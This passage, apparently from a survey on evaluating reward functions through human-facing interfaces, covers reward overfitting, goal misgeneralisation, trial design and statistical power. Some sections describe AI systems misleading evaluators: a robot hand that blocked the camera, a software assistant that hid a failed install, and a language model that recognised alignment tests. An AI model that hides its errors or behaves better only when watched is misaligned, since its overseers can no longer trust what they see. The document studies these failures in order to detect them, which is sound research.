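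The 68% comes from a fairly strict test. The margin was 20,000 steps over all of training, or only 4 steps per episode, and a single loss to an earlier attempt with any of the three algorithms was enough for a reward function to count as overfitted. Booth and colleagues also set aside the experts' own choices of algorithm and settings. The study used one small grid world, so it is good evidence that reward functions can be overfitted to a training method, but not that two thirds of them are overfitted in other environments.

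The remedy is to train each candidate reward function again with other algorithms and random seeds, and show the results together. Two candidates, three algorithms and five seeds make 30 training runs. At the 3 to 11 minutes that Booth and colleagues needed for each agent, these would take 1.5 to 5.5 hours if run one after another. If a candidate's behaviour changes with the algorithm, a single agent isn't enough to judge the reward function. In a small environment, the program can calculate the best policy directly instead of training agents, as Booth and colleagues did to check whether the experts' reward functions were valid.

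Some faults in a reward function can be found without any agent. Knox and colleagues list eight sanity checks for a reward function, and one is to work out how much risk it tolerates. The reward function for the self-driving car discussed earlier favours setting out over staying parked as long as the chance of a crash is below one in six. Most people would reject it on learning that, even if the displayed car drove well.

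Knox and colleagues also advise designers to change a reward in response to observed behaviour only to make it measure outcomes better, and to put hints that help the agent learn in a separate term. In 13 of the 19 autonomous driving publications they reviewed, the reward included such hints. One example is a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably.

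### Stronger agents

To keep the display fast, an interface may use a planner that does less computation than the finished robot's. This is risky even if the simpler planner works well. Suppose a gap in the hedge on map 1 leads through a neighbour's flower bed, and the reward function has no term for flower beds. A planner that searches only a few routes may miss the gap and send the robot round the lawn. The person approves that behaviour, but the finished robot's more thorough planner finds the gap and sends the robot through the flower bed.

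Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases where this kind of change is abrupt. As agents became more capable, they reached thresholds at which their behaviour changed qualitatively and the true reward fell sharply. A viewer who has only seen agents below such a threshold has no reason to expect the drop. The interface should therefore show each candidate with several amounts of planning or training, including the most the designer can run. Steady behaviour across the range is reassuring, though it can't rule out a threshold just beyond that range.

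### Agents that learn a different goal

In every case so far, the agent was at least trying to maximise the reward function it was given, but a trained agent may have learned to pursue something else. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first demonstrations. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and skilfully carried on to the end of the level.

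The reward function gave 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, as the designer wanted. But running to the right had earned the same reward in training and was apparently easier to learn. Someone who watched the training levels would approve the agent for the wrong reason. If they then watched a new level, they might reject a good reward function.

The alternative goal can be a colour or an object instead of a place. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. In a third task, the agent needed keys to open chests but earned reward only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agent routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests.

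Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result in CoinRun. Other tasks may need a larger share. In the mazes studied by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, some agents needed about 10%. They also prove why a small share may not be enough. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 2% of the mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.02 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may well produce this agent. By contrast, an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest achievable can't ignore the cheese, because it would then have high regret in a maze with the cheese elsewhere.

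That second guarantee assumes that the training method finds such an agent, and existing methods sometimes didn't. They have to estimate how well an agent could have done in each maze. In the task with keys and chests, the estimates were so poor that the most flexible method did worse than ordinary training on random mazes. With exact values instead, the same method was robust in all three tasks whenever training included at least a few revealing mazes.

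Abdel Sadek and colleagues also made a display that would suit an interface well. They kept the walls of one maze and the mouse's starting point fixed and moved only the cheese, producing 122 versions. They coloured each square by the return the agent earned when the cheese was there. An agent that has learned to go to the corner does well when the cheese is near the corner or on the way to it, and badly when it is elsewhere, so a viewer can see the problem at a glance instead of watching 122 clips. A designer could do the same with any object the agent is supposed to seek or avoid.

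Only agents that learn a policy in advance can learn a substitute goal, because a planner uses the reward function itself to search for a new route on each map. In small environments, the interface can show the planner's route next to the trained agent's. If the routes match on the training maps but differ on new ones, the designer should change the training rather than the reward weights.

It is still difficult to say exactly what a misgeneralising agent has learned. In the original tests, the CoinRun agent would have looked the same whether it was heading right or heading for the tall wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to conclude that it was heading right, and before then a caption such as "this agent wants to go right" would have been a guess.

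### What the camera misses

People judge behaviour from what they can see, but some of the most important quantities are not visible. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write reward functions, train agents on them and revise the functions. Two of its authors rated 257 clips of the resulting agents without knowing which method had produced each one. They scored how fully the agent had completed the task and, for most clips, separately scored how natural the behaviour looked.

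The clips came from four collections of simulated tasks. Meta-World has a robot arm that does tasks such as pressing buttons and opening drawers, Gym MuJoCo has simple moving bodies, and Assistax has a robot arm that cares for a patient. The HumanoidBench clips show a human-shaped robot whose task is to walk or crawl. The table compares the completion ratings with a score calculated from the simulation, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

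| Tasks | Clips | Average calculated score | Average human rating | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The two lowest correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax the raters were too generous. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the raters often couldn't tell from the camera's distance whether the tool was touching its target. On HumanoidBench the raters were harsher than the calculated score, and probably right. That score rewards a robot for staying upright and moving forward at the right speed, and scripted robots could score highly by hopping along backwards or rocking on the spot. So a weak correlation doesn't always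 mean that raters misjudged what they saw.

The worst example was an Assistax robot meant to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the reward function supplied with the task, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. In a video, this looks like one arm resting on another. A column for "maximum force on the patient" would have shown the problem, but only if someone had thought to include it.

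The two raters had co-written the paper and knew the tasks, so the exact correlations don't mean much, and the interval for Assistax starts at zero. The raters' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. On average, their high-confidence ratings were closest to the calculated score, but their low-confidence ratings were slightly closer than their medium-confidence ones. An interface can't rely on users to notice when the displayed behaviour leaves something out.

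Having a model score the clips instead of people doesn't help if the model sees the same pictures. The vision-language model tested in the paper matched the people on poor agents, but on the best agents its average error was about 0.42, almost twice theirs. Some of its clips were rendered from camera angles that hid the outcome. The researchers noticed this only because people looked at the clips and had them rendered again.

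### Behaviour that looks better than it is

People who choose among many candidates by appearance will tend to pick behaviour that looks good, whether or not it is. In an early example from 2017, a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback appeared to be grasping an object but had only placed itself between the object and the camera. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) mentions this case and sets out a theory of what happens when people see only part of what an agent does.

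They keep the usual formula for choices but replace the true return with the return the person would expect, given what that person can see and believes about the rest. Suppose a hedge on map 1 hides two of the four grass cells on the short route, and the viewer assumes the ground behind it is paved. With a true penalty of 2 per grass cell, the short route has a return of −14, but to this viewer it appears to be −6 − 2 × 2 = −10, which is better than the long route's −12. With β = 0.5, the viewer picks the short route with probability 0.73, compared with 0.27 if all four cells were visible. The program counts all four cells, so it treats a choice of the short route as evidence for A.

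Lang and colleagues call the difference of 4 between the apparent and true returns an *overestimation error*. Behaviour that produces a larger error than the truly best behaviour is *deceptive inflation*. In their example, a software assistant fails to install a driver and hides the error message. If the user takes the missing message to mean that the installation worked, their feedback rewards the assistant for hiding its errors. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the viewer, and the definition requires no intention to mislead.

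Viewers can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate behaviour they can't fully see. Suppose a paved route of 10 steps runs behind the hedge, and the viewer wrongly assumes that two of the hidden cells are grass. The route's true return is −10, but it appears to be −14, so the viewer prefers a 12-step route in full view. The robot then takes two unnecessary steps to make its behaviour look right. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, any behaviour that looks best but isn't must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

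The program can correct for a blocked view if it knows what the viewer believes about the hidden part. In the first hedge example, someone who chooses the short route believing that it crosses two grass cells is accepting those two cells to save six steps. If they make no mistakes, their penalty per cell is below 3, consistent with the true value of 2. If the program had counted all four cells, it would have put the penalty below 1.5 and ruled out the true value. Lang and colleagues found in small experiments that modelling the person's view can improve the agent's performance. They also show that, with such a model, the answers determine everything that matters about the return in some situations, while in others the remaining ambiguity allows arbitrarily large regret. A real program would also have to guess what the viewer believes.

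It is usually easier to improve the view. A second camera would have exposed the robot hand, and the simulator already has exact values for force, contact and speed, which the interface can put in the feature table. The program can also search for pairs of runs that look identical on the screen but have different feature counts. Each pair differs in something viewers can't judge from the pictures, so the interface should show the difference in words or numbers. For agents that work with software, this means recording error messages and changes to files separately from the agent's own report.

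### Agents that recognise a test

A robot that plans its route from map features does the same thing whether or not anyone is watching, unless one of the features reveals the test. Language models can often tell when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about behaviour in real use, though it doesn't show that the model would have behaved differently otherwise. A person who sees only the test transcripts can't tell whether the agent behaved well because it had recognised the test. An interface that compares such agents should therefore take its tasks from real work where possible, remove obvious signs of a test, and compare the displayed transcripts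 with a sample from actual use.

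## Testing whether an interface improves human judgement

A simulated user chooses by applying a formula to the true return of each option, which the test program supplies, so the display has no effect on its choice. If its true reward is B and β is 0.5, it picks the long route on map 1 with probability 0.953, whether the interface draws both routes clearly, plays two blurred videos or shows nothing. Simulated users can therefore help to compare ways of choosing questions, but not ways of displaying behaviour.

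Even on how to choose questions, simulations provide weaker evidence than they seem to. In most of those described so far, the simulated user answered according to the same formula the program used to interpret the answers. Success therefore shows that the method works if people answer that way, which is uncertain. A simulation's assumptions can also produce its result. The simulated users of Kompatscher and colleagues judged each behaviour with some random error, then compared the averages of two groups. Errors partly cancel in an average, so these users were likely to make fewer mistakes with groups than with single behaviours. However, a real person shown 16 videos may not average their judgements of them.

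Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that such models are too simple for designing and evaluating methods, and that better models would have to be personal, contextual and dynamic. Researchers can check the formula by teaching people a reward and comparing their answers with its predictions. Suppose people learn reward A and correctly pick the short route nine times out of ten on map 1. The routes differ by 2 in return, so β must be about 1.1. On map 2 they differ by 6, and the formula predicts one mistake in about 730 answers. If people still get one answer in ten wrong because their attention wanders, no value of β fits both maps. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that if the formula can't explain what people do when the reward is known, a program can't use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone.

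### Reward collected or quality of decisions

The formula also assumes that people compare the right quantity. When an interface shows short clips, people might judge each clip by the reward the agent collects in it or by how good the agent's decisions are. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested which of these better predicts real answers. They measure the quality of decisions by a clip's regret, which in a task without chance is

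V(start) − [reward in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the best return available from a state. Suppose someone's true reward is A, and the interface shows only the first three steps of each route on map 1, with the grass on steps 2 to 5 of the short route.

| First three steps, scored by A | Reward collected | Best return from there | Regret of the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −5 | −5 | 0 |
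| Long route | −3 | −9 | 2 |

A person who judges by reward collected prefers the long route, which hasn't touched any grass yet, while one who judges by decisions prefers the short route, which is better under A. The program has to assume one of these ways of judging. With β = 0.5 and even odds on A and B, a choice of the long clip raises the probability of B to 0.57 if the program assumes the person judges by reward collected, and to 0.78 if it assumes they judge by decisions.

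To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues taught crowdworkers a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. They expressed the rewards in dollars, such as $50 for reaching the destination and −$50 for hitting a sheep, and let people drive the van on practice maps. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

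Regret predicted these preferences better than reward collected did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing gives 0.69). This means the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer the person chose, and the other model about 54%, both only slightly better than a coin toss. Even so, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often when the program had few preferences to learn from.

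This problem disappears if nothing is random and the interface shows whole runs from the same start to the end of the task, because the two models then make identical predictions. It returns when chance affects the outcome. Buying a winning lottery ticket, for example, has a good outcome but was usually a bad decision, and people could reasonably base their preference on either. An interface that shows clips or random outcomes should therefore tell people whether to judge the outcome or the decision.

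### How the interface changes the answers

Stating this has an effect, though not always the intended one. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game to test whether they could influence people to judge one way or the other. They taught everyone the reward function and then changed the interface, the training or the question. The table shows how many answers matched each rule in the control group and in the group they tried to influence.

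| What the researchers changed | Matched "reward collected" | Matched "quality of decisions" |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure beside each path | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught people to apply the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught the rule in one game, tested in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

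Nobody told the 124 participants in the first experiment to use the displayed figures. Seeing the figures still changed their answers substantially, although the reward function was the same for everyone. An interface should therefore hide both a candidate's own score and its weights until the person has answered.

The later experiments had only 9 or 10 people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people towards judging paths by the reward collected, but asking about "better decision-making" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to make people judge by one rule significantly moved them towards a different one.

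Training can also be tiring. People who learned to calculate the quality of decisions and then had to learn a second game found it harder to concentrate than those who learned the simpler rule. They agreed with their rule more (6.6 against 4.8 out of 7) but didn't follow it any better than the control group.

The interface in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed its five volunteers each clip's return to use as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy. If a trial used the return as the correct answer, these choices would count as mistakes, even though they may reflect what the volunteers wanted.

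### Accuracy under different kinds of feedback

People's accuracy depends on the task. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave seven people five known reward functions on a grid of coloured tiles. For each function, participants compared five pairs of paths and gave five demonstrations by steering the agent. They were close to optimal in the comparisons, where they had unlimited time, a trace of each path and a count of the steps spent on each colour, much like the feature table recommended earlier.

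The researchers had made the demonstrations harder by running the game at six steps per second and having the agent keep sliding if the person didn't press a key. The study therefore doesn't prove that comparing is easier than demonstrating in general, but it does show why a program shouldn't use the same β for both. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from each person's answers on four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth. With demonstrations, this worked significantly better than a default of β = 1, but with comparisons it made no significant difference.

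They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone whose true reward is A picks the long route on map 1 by mistake. If the program started from even odds, its probability for A falls to 0.22 when it assumes β = 0.5, and to about 1 in 22,000 when it assumes β = 5. An interface with no data about its users should therefore start with a low β.

Measuring β also lets researchers compare displays, as long as the questions and the scale of the rewards stay the same. If a better display raises the share of correct answers on map 1 from 90% to 98%, β rises from 1.1 to 1.9. But β can't describe every kind of error. In simulations, fitting it helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. People who overestimate make the same mistake repeatedly, and the formula treats mistakes as random.

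### Designing a trial

A useful trial compares the new interface with a plain one that shows the same behaviour, for example as two videos side by side. If the new interface adds both a feature table and a risk display, the result applies only to the combination. To find out which part helped, researchers need a third version with only one of these additions.

For some of the tasks, people should work from a known reward, such as "each step costs $1 and each grass cell costs $2", so that every question has a correct answer. This tests whether people can recognise the behaviour that best fits a given set of values, but not whether the interface helps them work out what they value. The other tasks should use people's own preferences. These tasks have no known reward to score answers against, but researchers can let people try the result. In *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based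 Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (2025), 33 people compared clips of software that rearranged its own screens. The researchers trained an agent for each person from their answers, and the person then used both the resulting software and a version that didn't adapt.

People differ a great deal, so it helps if each participant uses both interfaces, with half starting on each. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) asked each participant the same 25 questions in virtual reality and in two flat views, and randomised the order of both the interfaces and the questions. Repeating the questions makes the answers directly comparable, but people may remember their earlier answers. Using two sets of equally difficult questions, swapped between interfaces for half the participants, would avoid this.

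The candidates should have neutral names and appear on the left or right at random, and participants shouldn't know which interface the researchers built. Both interfaces should get the same amount of time. A faster interface can then collect more answers, but these should count in its favour only if they lead to a better reward function.

That reward function should be tested in environments the participants never saw. Otherwise a reward function that does well on map 1 but badly on map 2, like the one with a penalty of 5, could be mistaken for a perfect choice. If the agents have to learn, one training run per participant isn't enough. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* repeated the learning and training five times for each participant, so that a lucky run wouldn't be mistaken for good feedback.

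Researchers also have to decide in advance whose data to exclude. Knox and colleagues removed anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which makes sense in a study of how attentive people form preferences. In a trial of interfaces, the same rule could hide an interface's faults, because a confusing display also leads to absurd answers. Screening people before they see either interface is safer. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) did this with a five-question quiz for crowdworkers who would be choosing images for a magazine cover.

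### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | Share of known-reward questions answered correctly | Counts small and large mistakes alike |
| Regret | True return lost by the chosen reward function in unseen environments | Needs a known reward |
| Calibration | Gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers | Needs many answers at each level of confidence |
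| Agreement | How often two people give the same answer | People may share a mistake or want different things |
| Time | Minutes spent, including learning the interface | A careless answer is quick |
| Workload | Ratings of effort, time pressure and frustration, usually on the NASA-TLX questionnaire | Easy tasks can still produce wrong answers |

One interface can lead people to make more correct choices than another and still produce more regret. If the true grass penalty is 2, choosing the wrong route adds 2 to the regret on map 1 and 4 on map 2. Ten mistakes on map 1 therefore produce a total regret of 20, whereas six mistakes on map 2 produce 24.

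Calibration matters because a person who knows they are unsure can ask for another map. If people are right 87% of the time with both interfaces but say they are 87% sure with the first and 97% sure with the second, the second interface is worse, even though its users probably feel better about it.

### Trust without accuracy

Studies of explanations for AI predictions show that people can easily approve of an explanation that doesn't make their judgements more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model led people to rely more on an AI's predictions. But reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and on average people's decisions were no more accurate and their confidence no better calibrated. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and more variable,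 so extra time isn't reliable evidence of better judgement.

Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered a question alone, then saw an AI's prediction, and then an explanation of it. The prediction raised their accuracy to 49.8%, well below the AI's own accuracy of roughly 76%. Their confidence rose over the course of the study, but the explanation did not improve their accuracy. A questionnaire about trust would not have revealed this. Similarly, developers in the Diplomacy study described earlier rated most of the summaries helpful, but when the researchers checked the summaries, few held up.

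These studies concern predictions, but an interface that marks one candidate as the program's best guess raises the same problem. A trial can measure it by including some known-reward tasks in which the program recommends the wrong candidate. People choose first, then see the recommendation and can change their answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared answers before and after a suggestion to separate warranted trust, which is switching from a wrong answer to a correct suggestion, from overtrust, which is switching to a wrong one. A single rate of accepting advice would have combined the two. Text explanations worked best for participants with experience of AI. Even so, these participants switched in 51.1% of the cases where they should have and in 36.9% of the cases where they shouldn't have.

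### How many judgements a trial needs

Small improvements take far more data than most trials collect. In the groupwise comparison trial, ten experts gave wrong preferences 12.8% of the time with the standard interface and 10.8% with the new one. Suppose these are the true error rates, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual two-sided 5% level. The number of independent judgements they need for each interface is about

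n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% chance. This gives 7.85 × 0.208 / 0.0004, or about 4,100 judgements per interface. The squared difference in the denominator is what makes small effects so expensive. To detect a fall from 12.8% to 6.4%, about 330 judgements would be enough.

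Answers from one person aren't independent, since a careless person makes more mistakes throughout. If different people use each interface, the researchers have to multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With 100 answers each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the trial needs about 24,300 answers per interface, from 243 people. It needs fewer if everyone uses both interfaces, because a person's general carelessness affects both and largely cancels out. An interface may still help some people more than others, and only adding more people can average out that variation.

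Suppose instead that ten people each give 100 judgements with each interface, and that all the judgements are independent. The trial has a 28% chance of detecting the two-point fall. If the observed fall is exactly two points, the 95% interval runs from an increase of 0.8 points to a fall of 4.8, so the new interface could be slightly worse or could remove more than a third of the errors. The observed fall would have to be at least 2.8 points to be statistically significant. Any significant improvement in a trial of this size would therefore overstate the true improvement by at least 40%.

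A study with ten or eleven people can still detect a large effect. Detecting a rise in correct choices from 65% to 93%, as in the first Trajectory Alignment Coefficient trial, takes about 30 independent judgements per condition, and its 11 participants gave 44. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treated every answer as a separate sample in their significance tests. That hardly matters for a 27-point shift among 124 people, but the 10-point shift from rewording the question comes from 9 people per group who each gave almost 50 answers, so it is less certain than its p-value suggests.

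Some other recent trials had more than ten participants. In the study by Tung and colleagues, 25 people taught robots, and 33 people tried the adaptive software in another trial. Neither trial asked people to choose between reward functions, and a trial of either size would need more than 120 independent answers from each person per interface to detect a two-point change in errors.

### RLHF-Blender

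Building two interfaces and the software to compare them is a lot of work for a single trial. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes a configurable platform that could do much of this work. Researchers can switch each part of its interface on or off. Participants can rate a run with a slider, drag several runs into order, correct an action, give a demonstration or brush over the important part of an image. The platform converts this feedback into one format, stores it with the time and an anonymous user number, and passes it to a program that learns a reward.

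A researcher could create the baseline by disabling everything except a comparison of two runs. The platform can pick runs at random, in order of increasing quality or by how much the program would learn from them, and it can switch methods during a session. Metz and colleagues suggest switching methods to mix in runs with a known reward throughout the session, and to repeat some questions as a check on consistency. A single calibration at the start could miss changes as people tire or improve with practice.

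Metz and colleagues also propose breaking β down by type of feedback, task and stage of training. This would take a lot of data, since four types, five tasks and three stages already make 60 combinations, and they acknowledge that measuring them all is generally infeasible. A trial of one interface can avoid most of this by keeping the task and the type of feedback fixed.

The platform collects feedback on behaviour, so researchers comparing reward functions would have to plan with each candidate beforehand and load the resulting runs. They would also have to add the feature table and the risk display as custom parts. The optional view that shows participants an estimate of how good their feedback is should stay off during the trial, because it would teach them the answers. Metz and colleagues had not yet tested the platform in a large user study when they published the design, so a pilot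 with a few people should come first.
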